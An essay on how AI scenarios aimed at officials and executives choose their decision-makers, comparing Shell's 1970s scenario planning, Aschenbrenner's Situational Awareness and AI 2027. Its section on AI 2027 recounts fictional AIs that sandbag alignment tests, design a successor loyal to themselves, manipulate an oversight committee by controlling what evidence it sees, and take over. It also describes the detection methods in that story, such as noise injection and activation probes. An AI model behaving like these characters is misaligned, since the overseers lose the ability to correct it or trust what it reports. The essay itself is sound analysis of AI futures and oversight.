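# AI scenarios written to persuade officials and executives, and how their audience shapes their cast

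## Scenarios as advocacy, and four explanations of who appears in them

An AI scenario describes one possible future of artificial intelligence as a sequence of events. Research groups and governments have published many in the 2020s. Some deal with the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. Some also include an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration of AI progress that begins once AI does the research itself. Officials use scenarios to test their policies, and forecasters write them to commit themselves to details that others can check later. Scenarios also persuade readers, as their authors know.

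The best-known scenarios depend on choices by very few people. In *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025), a joint committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to slow down. In its successor, AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a US president chooses among five plans. The authors may write about presidents, officials and company chiefs because those are the readers they hope to reach. Or perhaps a few people really will decide, and the authors are only describing what they see.

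### Who acts, who decides, who reads

The cast of a scenario is the people and institutions that act in it, not those who only suffer or react. A decider is a cast member whose choice changes how the scenario ends. A scenario can describe a million laid-off workers at length without including them in its cast. If they strike and shut a data centre, they join the cast, and if the strike changes the ending, they are deciders. A scenario splits into different endings at its branch point, and the quickest way to find the deciders is to see who chooses there.

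The intended readers, the people the authors hope to influence, may differ from the actual readers. *AI 2027* drew about a million unique visitors to its website, according to a funding pitch by AI Futures Project, the small nonprofit behind both scenarios. The forum post *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* counts US Vice President Vance among the readers. The authors' statements about their audience are mixed. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, said in episode *50* of the interview podcast AXRP (2026) that scenarios are a good medium for a wide audience. But the funding pitch opens by complaining that many people in influential positions barely pay attention to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI 2040 Plan A thread* wrote, "Always struggled to understand who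 these are supposed to be for," and doubted that politicians would get past the stranger parts.

### How a prediction can also be advocacy

A predictive scenario is its authors' best guess of what will happen, while a prescriptive scenario shows what they think should happen. *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal and denies being a "recommendation or exhortation". AI Futures Project describes *AI 2040* as primarily a recommendation, although the team also predicts what would follow if governments took its advice.

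So one text can mix the two kinds. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that the hopeful ending of *AI 2027* forecasts what governments would do but is optimistic about alignment, the work of getting AI to pursue the goals its developers intended. (An AI that pursues other goals is misaligned.) He saw the reverse in the successor, which is optimistic about governments and forecasts the alignment work. Lifland accepted this comparison.

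Government planners often want exploratory scenarios, which are meant only to be plausible. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), which British officials use to test their policies, combines six major uncertainties into five contrasting futures and assigns them no probabilities.

A predictive scenario can be advocacy even when its writers sincerely believe it, partly because a forecast of avoidable disaster is also a warning. The *AI 2027* team hoped to start a conversation about steering toward better futures, and said it preferred slowing down to racing.

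A less obvious reason is a problem that arises in writing any detailed forecast, which Lifland described on AXRP. If a drastic event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, an author who always writes down the most likely development will leave it out every month. But the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%, so the finished story will be too calm. A realistic scenario therefore has to contain some unlikely events, and the author cannot choose them by probability alone. The choice also depends on taste, emphasis and a sense of the audience. Lifland said the team wrote two endings partly because a single ending would make them look too confident and two would appeal to a wider range of people.

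None of this makes the forecast dishonest. The team also learned from writing the story, because even after trying for some time, they could not write a good ending that seemed realistic and did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months.

### Shell and the manager's mental map

People were writing scenarios for those in power long before AI policy existed. The best known of these writers was Pierre Wack, an economist and former magazine editor. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), the oil company Shell brought him in to win the attention of its most senior executives. Wack ran Shell's scenario work from 1971 to 1981 and described it in two articles for Harvard Business Review.

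The first, Wack's *Scenarios: Uncharted Waters Ahead* (1985), begins with a failure. Shell's planners had already concluded that the oil market would soon favour sellers over buyers. They drew up four scenarios that varied the obvious unknowns, such as economic growth and the taxes producing countries would charge. The scenarios were consistent and covered a wide range, but Shell's top managers could not use them.

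The planners then turned to the "characters on the stage", as Wack put it, and asked what each would want. Iran's reserves would soon shrink relative to its production, so Iran would come to prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground. Since no country had both large reserves and a great need for cash, none had a motive to pump as much as the West expected to use.

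In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. One led to a supply disruption. The other showed managers who expected steady growth what would have to be true for business to go on as usual. One scenario in this second family required three miracles: large finds in every oil region at once, producing countries willing to deplete their only asset, and no war or accident while the world had no spare capacity.

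Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the material. Wack concluded that every manager works from a mental model of the world, which he called a "microcosm", and that a scenario that leaves this model unchanged is "like water on a stone". He set out to change how particular people saw their situation rather than to produce a good document. The 1973 scenarios therefore carried different messages for different managers. Exploration staff heard that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and refiners heard that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry. Wack's second article, *Scenarios: Shooting the Rapids* (1985), opens by applying the same standard to six scenarios he had heard a well-known futurist present. He found them beautifully written but "impenetrable" for the managers who would hear them.

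The main source on how well the method worked is Wack himself, and he concedes that the oil embargo of October 1973 convinced the remaining doubters. It is hard to say how much the scenarios would have achieved without it. Shell also briefed the governments of the main oil-consuming countries, and came away expecting them to react only after the event. Andersson (2020), in *Ghost in a Shell*, a history that draws on the scenario archives, finds much hyperbole in the management literature that followed Wack's articles. She argues that the scenarios also served Shell's interests by picturing an oil industry full of innovation at a time when OPEC, the oil exporters' cartel, and the Club of Rome, a think tank that warned of limits to growth, were calling oil a limited resource.

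The decision-makers in the Shell scenarios were mostly governments, in Tehran, Riyadh and elsewhere. Wack wrote for Shell's managers, who had to work out their own response to what those governments did. The Government Office for Science's scenarios similarly assume no new policy from the UK government, so that officials can try out their own. *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* instead include characters with jobs like the reader's and show them making decisions.

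### What one reader is worth

A theory of change is an author's account of how publishing a text should lead to a better outcome. AI Futures Project set out much of its own in the funding pitch. It argued that influential people pay too little attention, and that people who do work on the problem make foreseeable mistakes, such as giving too little weight to the US executive branch. The team therefore proposed detailed forecasts, a "playbook" for that branch, and tabletop exercises, in which senior officials in Washington would act as governments or companies in a developing crisis. Most of this belongs to the inside route, the attempt to change AI policy by persuading officials, their staff and company leaders directly. The public route works through voters, protest, unions, courts and the press.

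A simple formula shows why an author might choose one route over the other:

value of persuading a reader = chance the reader takes part in the decision × how far the text shifts the reader's choice × chance that the choice changes the outcome

The middle term is the rise in the probability that the reader picks the option the author favours. In an example with invented numbers, the official has a 1 in 20 chance of sitting on the deciding committee, and one vote there has a 1 in 5 chance of settling the matter. For each voter, the last term combines a 1 in 10 million chance that one vote tips the election with a 1 in 10 chance that the election changes what happens with AI.

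| | One official | Each of a million voters |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of taking part | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Shift in choice | 10 percentage points | 1 percentage point |
| Chance the choice changes the outcome | 1 in 5 | 1 in 100 million |
| Value per reader | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 billion |
| Value of all readers together | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 |

On these numbers, one official is worth twenty times as much as a million voters. Even if a better text moved every voter by ten points instead of one, the million would still be worth only half as much as the official. But changing the probabilities in the last row can reverse the comparison. If the election is sure to settle AI policy, and the voters live where one vote has a 1 in a million chance of tipping it, the million voters are worth five times as much as the official. The voters can also come out ahead on their original numbers if no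 single committee decides and the outcome emerges over years from legislatures, courts and many companies. If that lowers the official's chance of changing the outcome from 1 in 5 to 1 in 1,000, the voters are worth ten times as much as the official.

The result depends on how few people decide and how suddenly. Lifland said on AXRP that in a fast intelligence explosion there might come a point after which "it all flowed through this one choice about how to direct the future". He called this a simplification, and he also took slower paths seriously. His median for the time from fully automated coding to superintelligence was two years, but he gave about a one in five chance that it would take more than ten, which is long enough to include at least two US presidential elections.

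The formula leaves out how hard it is to reach each reader, and officials can be hard to reach. It also assumes that the author is right. If a mistaken text persuades an official, it does as much harm as a correct text would do good.

### Four explanations of an elite cast

An author who believes that a few people will decide the outcome has reason both to put them in the story and to address it to them. A match between cast and audience therefore proves little by itself, and there are at least four competing explanations for it.

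The first explanation is the intended reader. People attend to a story in which someone in their position has something to do, and authors who want their attention write accordingly. Wack reported that some of Shell's later scenarios went unused because they did not address managers' deepest concerns. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, chose the variables for its AI scenarios by "decision relevance", meaning how much they could alter major choices about policy, investment and research. Its funding pitch, *AI scenarios for EU policymakers*, promises to help policymakers understand the role the EU can play. If this explanation holds, changing the reader changes the cast. Strikes should affect the outcome in a scenario for trade unionists, and firms and markets should determine it in one for investors. To avoid circularity, evidence about the intended reader has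 to come from outside the cast, such as from pitches, briefings and interviews. The explanation also has to specify beforehand whether the reader should appear in the story, because Shell's managers and British officials received scenarios that left out their own moves, and without that prediction any cast would fit.

But perhaps power over AI really is concentrated, and an honest scenario has to show that. In that case, the cast would be the same for any audience. AI Futures Project argues that even if companies succeed in aligning their systems, a tiny group or a single person could control the world's only army of superintelligences for some months. The Government Office for Science, which writes for different readers, also expects a few large companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI up to 2030. This is a weaker claim than saying that a few people will make the decisions, since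 each company has boards, staff, customers and regulators.

Storytelling alone could produce a small cast, even without political motives. Readers can follow a dozen people in a room far more easily than a thousand agencies adjusting to one another, and a branch point is clearest when somebody has to vote. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote several drafts of *AI 2027*, and Lifland told AXRP that this was probably a very large part of the scenario's success. If storytelling explains the cast, any vivid story should have few deciders, even one for the general public, while drier formats for officials should have more of them or none. Storytelling explains the number of deciders better than their rank, since a novelist could just as well make the ending depend on a nurse or a dockworker.

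The last explanation is that authors write about the institutions they know. According to the biographies in *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Thomas Larsen had founded the Center for AI Policy, and Romeo Dean had been a fellow at another AI policy institute. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, dozens of them specialists in AI governance or AI technical work. Authors with that background might put a committee of insiders at the centre whoever they were writing for. If so, the same team should keep the same decision-makers when it writes for the public, and a union organiser or a judge writing for the White House should choose different ones. The explanation that power really is concentrated also predicts that a team will keep its cast when its audience changes, so only scenarios by outsiders can distinguish the two explanations.

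## Situational Awareness: a few hundred insiders and a government project

In June 2024, the year before *AI 2027*, Leopold Aschenbrenner published *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* (2024), a 165-page series of online essays on how he expected superintelligence to arrive by the end of the decade. Aschenbrenner, then in his early twenties, had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people, until the company dismissed him that spring. He called his account the single most likely scenario for the rest of the decade, so the series is a predictive scenario, although it contains more argument than story.

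### From trend lines to a government project

Aschenbrenner estimates that the computing power behind the largest AI systems roughly triples each year, and that better algorithms provide a similar gain. Multiplied together, these give a factor of about ten a year, or ten thousand over four years. He adds the gains from "unhobbling", his word for changes such as turning a chatbot into an agent that can work on long tasks. In his comparison, OpenAI's models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He argues that a second jump of that size would make AGI plausible by 2027.

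Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this forecast rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. AI has advanced quickly since then, and Aschenbrenner's expectations of how governments would respond are now more doubtful than the forecast.

Aschenbrenner argues that once AI can do the work of an AI researcher, a company could run hundreds of millions of copies. They could make ten years of algorithmic progress, about five orders of magnitude at the current rate, in a year or less. On publication day, in a long interview with his friend, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Leopold Aschenbrenner*), he sketched a training cluster for 2030 that would cost a trillion dollars and use more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thought private companies might be able to build it, but with difficulty.

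*Situational Awareness* next discusses the theft of a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the finished system, and of the algorithmic secrets behind it. In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner was more worried about the secrets. He thought they could soon be worth as much as a computing cluster ten to a hundred times larger, yet thousands of people at the laboratories had access to them, with almost no background checks. Google DeepMind, which he thought probably had the best security, rated itself at level 0 on a scale that ran to 4. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months.

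China could then catch up, because it builds power plants much faster than the United States does. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the US-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. He also thinks safety depends on the lead, because a country that is two years ahead, rather than two months, can stop for six months to check whether its systems are aligned.

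In *IV. The Project*, he expects all this to lead to a government project, with officials starting to ask around 2026 or 2027 whether America needs a Manhattan Project for AGI. In his scenario, the leading laboratories then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. The intelligence explosion is under way by 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence exists by 2030. He argues that the state has to be in charge because no chief executive should command such a weapon, only the state can protect it from foreign spies, and events will move too fast for ordinary regulation.

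Aschenbrenner insists that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive", but the same chapter calls The Project the only sane option, so he is recommending what he predicts. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds it odd that a man who says he would almost never advocate heavy government involvement in industry calls for what Dubach considers the largest peacetime nationalisation in American history. Aschenbrenner had partly anticipated this objection, writing that the project need not be literal nationalisation and might look more like the Pentagon's contracts with Boeing or Lockheed Martin.

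### Who acts, and who is missing

Situational Awareness estimates that perhaps a few hundred people understand what is coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI laboratories. A more varied group has to act on it. Laboratory leaders must accept strict security even if it slows their research, intelligence agencies must vet the staff, and Congress must pay. Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO members join a coalition of democracies. The opponents are the Chinese Communist Party and its Ministry of State Security.

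The clearest decision-maker is whoever runs The Project. Aschenbrenner imagines this leader looking at ambiguous alignment measurements and wondering whether to delay the next training run by three months, while intelligence reports suggest that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. The president hardly matters, since Aschenbrenner expects that "the USG will wake from its slumber" under any administration. He writes about the US government as though it were one person. It has one plan, and can only start it early or late and run it well or badly, while the president in *AI 2040* has five plans to choose from.

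Voters, unions and people who lose their jobs to AI have no part in The Project. Courts and Congress appear mainly as checks on the government once it has the technology. Patel raised this gap in the interview, asking why politicians would want to speed up AI if it would raise energy prices, automate jobs and anger climate campaigners. Aschenbrenner replied that much depended on how strongly people felt the stakes, and cited the scale of mobilisation in the world wars. Patel later pointed out that American arms factories had lost millions of hours of work to strikes as late as 1941. Aschenbrenner answered that the country had been badly unprepared in other ways too, but had still managed to get organised. In his account, public alarm can push the government to act, as it did in the Covid pandemic, but public opposition never stops The Project.

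The cast also shrinks over time. Aschenbrenner told Patel that lab employees had a lot of power in 2024 and would lose it once AI could do their jobs. After that, a few people would be in charge, along with politicians, generals and their "armies of automated AIs".

### An appeal to the people in the room

The introduction divides the world into people who have seen the future and people who have not. It describes a small group who trusted the trend lines, put up with mockery and turned out to be right, while stock analysts think the boom is nearly over and pundits think chatbots only predict the next word. Readers who agree with Aschenbrenner can immediately feel part of this group, while even a well-argued disagreement seems to mark a reader as someone who has not yet seen the future. Aschenbrenner concedes that the group may be wrong about the next few years and end up as an odd footnote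 in history. He gives no source for the figure of a few hundred, which seems to be his impression of his own circle.

In *V. Parting Thoughts*, Aschenbrenner presents membership of this small group as a duty. He warns that the calm leaders and heroic scientists whom children imagine taking charge in a crisis are not coming. He says he knows, or is one acquaintance away from, everyone who could plausibly run The Project. He writes that the people trying to hold things together are "you and your buddies and their buddies", and that the fate of the world rests on them for the next few years.

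His history of the atomic bomb makes the same appeal. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard pressed his colleague Enrico Fermi to keep a measurement of graphite secret. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. German scientists had made a faulty measurement of their own and, with nothing to check it against, took a wrong path that Aschenbrenner thinks doomed their bomb programme. Szilard may have changed the course of the war by nagging a colleague in private, and a young AI researcher could easily imagine doing the same.

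Aschenbrenner appears to contradict himself by saying that his readers hold the fate of the world and that the government project will happen whatever they do. He resolves this by leaving open how early the government acts, which allies join, and whether the project is competent, all of which readers can still influence.

Aschenbrenner was fairly open about whom he wanted to reach. He told Patel that people discussing AGI at San Francisco parties always focus on private laboratories, and said, "I want to challenge that assumption." He also complained that nobody had stood up in front of AI researchers and told them how much their work mattered to national security and to the free world. He ends the chapter on The Project with "See you in the desert, friends", a reference to the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. He opens his announcement of *SITUATIONAL AWARENESS* with a stock-market term,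 claiming that virtually nobody is "pricing in" what is coming.

Situational Awareness addresses AI researchers and investors at least as directly as officials. This only partly fits the idea that authors cast their intended readers as characters. Researchers are in the story, but the government takes control of their work, and investors appear mostly as a source of money. Aschenbrenner had also just left one of the laboratories he was writing about, so he might have chosen much the same cast for any audience.

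### Readers, money and decisions

The series attracted readers quickly. Within three weeks, Axios published ten takeaways from it in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), calling it eye-opening but warning that it relied on a lot of speculation. Son (2026) wrote in *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* that the series became required reading in Silicon Valley.

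There is less evidence from Washington. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure a national effort, credits Aschenbrenner with bringing the idea of a Manhattan Project for superintelligence into the mainstream. It also links to a post about the series by Ivanka Trump, the president's daughter. And it cites the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress and formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI a few months after the series came out.

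Trump's post shows that the series had reached people close to power. The recommendation is better evidence of influence, but still weak. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years, so the commission could have picked it up elsewhere. Evidence that a commissioner changed position after reading the series would be much stronger, but even that would only show influence on a nonbinding recommendation.

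It is hard to say what persuaded Aschenbrenner's investors. Patel introduced him as the founder of a new investment firm with backing from Patrick and John Collison, Daniel Gross and Nat Friedman. These four committed before the series was public, so its publication cannot explain their decision, though its ideas may. Fortune (2025) spoke to investors who said both the essays and his early bets showed unusual foresight, while critics dismissed him as more hype than insight. Son reports that the fund, also named Situational Awareness, had gained more than 1,000% since its launch by June 2026 and held $45 billion in assets at its peak that July. Returns that high attract investors whether or not they have read the 165-page series.

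The fund then collapsed as chip stocks fell and lenders demanded more collateral. Aschenbrenner had to sell all his leveraged stock bets to the investment firm Citadel at a discount, which left about $10 billion. Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, adds that bets against software companies such as Adobe had also gone wrong. By November, according to Hedgeweek's *Aschenbrenner plots Situational Awareness relaunch*, he was exploring plans to rebuild the fund and return to leveraged trading. The losses do not refute his forecasts, because heavy borrowing can ruin an investor who is right about the long run. The earlier gains did not confirm what he had written about governments either. But the fund gave him a financial interest in other people believing that AI would need far more chips and electricity.

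### The forecasts by December 2026

*Retrospective Book Review*, written after a group spent two and a half months reading the series and checking its predictions, notes that only 13% of the decade in the series' subtitle had passed. By December 2026 the figure was 25%, and several of the most important dates were still to come.

| Forecast | Date given | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
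| Washington asks whether it needs a Manhattan Project for AGI | About 2026–27 | Partly true, and early: a commission proposed one in 2024 |
| Key AGI breakthroughs leak to China | By June 2026 | Unproven |
| The leading laboratories merge into a national effort | By 2027–28 | Had not happened |
| Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power | By 2027–28 | Had not happened |
| The core research team moves to a secure site | Late 2026 to 2028 | Had not happened |

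The government did take up the language of a race. *Please don't win the AI race* quotes President Trump's declaration that America is going to win it, and describes a government adding its support to the hundreds of billions of dollars AI companies already spend each year. This falls short of The Project because the companies are still in charge. When Aschenbrenner's fund needed cash in July 2026, it offered to sell a stake in Anthropic, among other assets, so at least one leading laboratory still had private shareholders.

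The forecast of a leak is hard to score because a successful theft may never become public. *America's Superintelligence Project* says all the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly" penetrated by China. That claim is about access and does not identify a stolen breakthrough. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, but this does not prove theft, because a rival can also catch up without stealing anything. Patel had made this point in the interview, noting that several people invented the light bulb at around the same time.

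Aschenbrenner's complaint about weak security has held up better. *Implications of the AI security gap*, written the year after the series, finds AI companies still far from able to resist attacks by a state. *Security*, a talk by a co-leader of a cross-industry task force of about 40 people, describes an effort to give American laboratories the option of the highest level of protection within three years. Aschenbrenner had called for a crash programme with the intelligence agencies, to start in 2024.

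### Whether a race story helps to start the race

A forecast that a race with China is unavoidable could come true partly because officials read and believe it. American officials who believe it have reason to spend more, keep more secret and stop looking for an agreement. Chinese officials who see this have reason to do the same, and each side's preparations then confirm the other's fears.

*Counter-considerations on AI arms races* examines the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough to allow complete world domination. If superintelligence gives no such advantage, coming second is bearable and there is less reason to rush.

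Patel asked Aschenbrenner why America should start from a hawkish position toward China rather than a cooperative one. Aschenbrenner replied that he was mostly describing what would happen, and that he would welcome a deal but doubted it would hold. He thinks a deal on AI would be like cutting nuclear arsenals to zero, where the first side to cheat and build a bomb gains an enormous advantage. With AI, three months of secret progress could be enough to win. Cutting arsenals from 60,000 warheads to 10,000 is more stable, because a side that secretly builds a few thousand more gains almost nothing when each can still destroy the other. He would therefore offer China a deal only once the democracies were clearly ahead. They would then share the peaceful benefits of the technology and promise not to interfere in China's affairs.

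Patel suggested that AI might be easier to police than nuclear weapons, because satellites can detect data centres and their energy use, and a cruise missile could destroy one. Aschenbrenner thought this made the situation more dangerous, because the side that was behind would be tempted to strike first, and America might have to protect its data centres by threatening nuclear retaliation. But his plan runs the same risk, since it requires China to watch America pull decisively ahead. He admitted that the plan was terrible, but thought a close race would be worse.

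This answers the question of whether a treaty would last, but not the objection that telling Americans they are in a race makes the race more likely or more intense. Aschenbrenner's partial reply is that China's leaders will notice AGI anyway as revenues and data centres grow, in which case one essay series makes little difference. But he also wrote that the "saving grace" in 2024 was that China had probably not fully woken up to AGI. He told Patel that he would probably have kept quiet about security if the laboratories could already resist ordinary espionage, because he did not want to alert China further. He knew that publishing carried this risk and decided that the warning was worth it. The series' effect on policy in Beijing, if any, is even harder to establish than its effect in Washington.

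## AI 2027: a committee decides whether to slow down

Kokotajlo and his co-authors published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, ten months after Aschenbrenner's series. They replaced his single-minded US government with a worried president, a divided cabinet, spies, diplomats and finally a committee whose vote decides whether humanity survives. The story runs month by month from mid-2025, and its most important political events take place in 2027. The authors chose that year for the arrival of AGI because they considered it the most likely, although their median forecasts were somewhat later.

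### From OpenBrain to the leaked memo

AI 2027 centres on a fictional company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real firm. OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind. It concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, so each model in its Agent series helps to build the next. China's leading company, DeepCent, is also fictional. In mid-2026 the General Secretary of the Chinese Communist Party, long suspicious of software companies, gives in to his party's hawks and begins to nationalise Chinese AI research around DeepCent.

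By January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2, which triples the pace of its algorithmic research, and the company keeps the model secret. In a footnote, *AI 2027* lists who knows what Agent-2 can do: 200 OpenBrain employees, 50 government officials and several Chinese spies. Of the employees, 140 work on making the models more capable and ten work on alignment. Fifteen of the officials are from the White House.

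AI 2027 has OpenBrain show Agent-2 to the executive branch in February because no other institution can still stop the company. The president receives a memo with options from business as usual to full nationalisation. His advisers, who come from the tech industry, argue against nationalisation, and he instead adds some security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. These come too late to stop Chinese agents, who copy Agent-2's weights in under two hours. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, which do little damage, and both countries move forces around Taiwan.

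OpenBrain builds Agent-3 in March and Agent-4 in September. By then the company is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 at about 50 times human thinking speed and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned because its training mostly rewards success at difficult tasks. Honesty counts for less, and OpenBrain can check it only in a few narrow areas, so Agent-4 develops the goals that score best in training, which differ from those in the company's written specification. It intends to design its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 rather than OpenBrain.

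The safety staff find clues to this but no proof. Agent-3, which tests the new model, adds random noise to copies of it and finds that they get better at some alignment tasks. That makes sense if Agent-4 has been trying to do those tasks badly. Probes of its internal activity also show it thinking about deception and takeover more often than its work requires. The staff ask to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. The executives are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

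In October a whistleblower leaks the staff's memo to the New York Times. The White House, by now afraid of both the model and the company, extends its contract with OpenBrain to create an Oversight Committee.

### Two votes between survival and extinction

The committee consists of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. AI 2027 does not name the members or give the number from each group. Some researchers ask the committee to stop all use of Agent-4 inside the company. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away the American lead. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise in which OpenBrain adds safety training and monitoring but continues at almost full speed. The story branches here, and readers of the website click on the ending they want.

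In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes some quick fixes, the warning signs disappear, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5 as it intended. Agent-5 is better at office politics than any group of people. It makes sure the committee sees evidence in its favour and none against it. AI 2027 says this is not especially hard, since the members have already decided that things are probably fine.

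The United States has one more chance to stop when China's General Secretary, frightened by his own safety experts' warnings, offers large concessions in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why he would stop when America is winning, and he agrees with them. Senior officials soon spend hours a day with Agent-5. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that secretly serves their own goals, while human leaders still pretend to be in charge. In 2030 the AI that the two sides built together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

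In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers. It catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts the model down. The replacement models reason in English that people can read, and by January 2028 the company has a model that is both capable and aligned.

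Meanwhile, the president uses the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry, to close the AGI projects of five rival companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. The rivals' chief executives cooperate in return for a place in the new arrangement. The committee expands to five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. Any change to the AI's goals now needs the full committee's approval.

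The president then decides to try to defeat China rather than make a deal, and both countries build robot armies. They avoid war only because their superintelligences negotiate a treaty. By 2030 there are cures for many diseases, a basic income and a world government under obvious American control.

If the same ten people vote in both endings, two changed votes separate this future from extinction. Voting to slow down delays OpenBrain's superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. The delay matters only because the researchers succeed so quickly.

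### Who decides, who warns and who reacts

| | Who | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Oversight Committee | Votes at the branch point; controls the AIs in the slowdown ending |
| | US president | Declines to nationalise OpenBrain; rejects a pause with China in the race ending; merges the American projects in the slowdown ending |
| | OpenBrain's leaders | Keep Agent-2 secret; sit on the committee; talk the president out of a pause |
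| | Chinese leadership | Nationalises research; orders the theft of Agent-2; asks for a treaty; comes to trust DeepCent's AI |
| Warn | OpenBrain's safety staff | Collect the evidence against Agent-4 and ask for it to stop |
| | Whistleblower | Leaks the memo |
| | Outside evaluators | Find that a cheaper public model could help amateurs to design a bioweapon |
| React | Congress | Issues subpoenas; pays displaced workers in the slowdown ending |
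| | Allied governments | Learn late what the models can do, then hold summits to demand a pause |
| | Rival US companies | Ask for regulation to slow OpenBrain, too late; later join it or fall behind |
| | The public | Protests, disapproves and votes |

Some of these placements are debatable. Without the whistleblower there would be no committee, so the leak may matter more than anything the president does before it. But the leak happens in both endings, so it cannot explain why they differ. OpenBrain's employees also have some power, since the White House considers replacing the chief executive with someone it trusts but gives up after the employees protest. By 2028 the AIs are making many of the decisions by giving advice that people approve.

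Congress has the smallest role relative to its legal powers. *AI 2027* explains in a footnote that Congress and the courts can't stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. The first reason depends on the pace of the story. Only weeks pass between the leak and the vote, and Congress could hardly pass a serious law in that time. But *AI 2027* also calls it plausible that AI would develop up to five times more slowly during this period. The events of 2027 would then last until the end of 2031, with a presidential election and two congressional elections in between. It would be strange for Congress to do nothing but issue subpoenas in all that time.

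Having a single dominant company also keeps the number of deciders small. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later variant of the story by AI Futures Project, gives OpenBrain two strong competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only a month behind. The team wrote it because several companies were still competing for the lead at the start of 2026. With rivals that close, a vote by one company's committee would be much less likely to determine whether AI development slows down.

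OpenBrain's dominance may also reflect Kokotajlo's time at OpenAI. In *se gyges response to ai 2027*, an exchange on the forum LessWrong, a commenter defends him by noting that he left OpenAI over safety. The critic replies that leaving a company shows at least one serious disagreement with it, but not that the former employee has dropped its other assumptions. The critic mainly has in mind assumptions about how fast AI will improve, many of which would be worth a great deal to OpenAI if true. The same might apply to assumptions about who holds power.

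### An unhappy public with little power

The public appears often and is nearly always unhappy. In late 2026, 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington, but AI 2027 mentions this in half a sentence and nothing comes of it. By July 2027, 25% of Americans approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure, for a net approval of −35%. In August, net approval is falling towards −40%. After the leak in October, 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, which puts it at the top of Gallup's poll for the first time.

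AI 2027 expects AI to be unpopular but doubts that this will change much. In August the White House understands that voters dislike AI, but it fears losing to China more. It offers job training and unemployment insurance, points to the booming stock market and returns to the arms race. The offer is more plausible than it sounds, because the economic damage is still limited. By October AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but it has also created new ones, and unemployment has risen by only one percentage point in a year.

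The New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2025), in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, asked Kokotajlo what people would do all day once AI had taken their jobs. Kokotajlo expected them to protest, and then "the companies and the governments will buy them off with handouts." Douthat, who had written about zoning, was more sceptical about the pace. He pointed out that even a superintelligence would need land and supply chains, which ordinary people control. He would bet on five to ten years between the design of a robot plumber and its production in large numbers of factories. Kokotajlo called this reasonable but expected governments to create special zones without red tape, because each would fear falling behind the other.

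Their underlying disagreement was about who can say no. The story needs a much larger cast if planning boards, landowners and local voters keep their usual power to delay things, but not if fear of China persuades the president to override them. Kokotajlo acknowledged that his answer is a guess about how a president would behave, and most of the story's politics depends on that guess.

Public opinion matters most at the branch point of the slowdown ending, where AI 2027 gives "immense public pressure" as one reason for the committee's vote to slow down. But the same leak and backlash also come before the vote to race in the other ending. In the scenario, public anger can push the committee towards caution, but the committee can ignore it.

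In the slowdown ending, voters have a more formal role through the 2028 presidential election. The committee could use its AI to choose the winner, but it gives both parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might blow the whistle and Congress, the courts and the public would react badly to a rigged election. At town halls, people ask the vice president, who is running for president, who controls the AIs. He alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to take control, he replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this. The election is more or less fair, but voters do not elect the committee, which is the most powerful body in the country.

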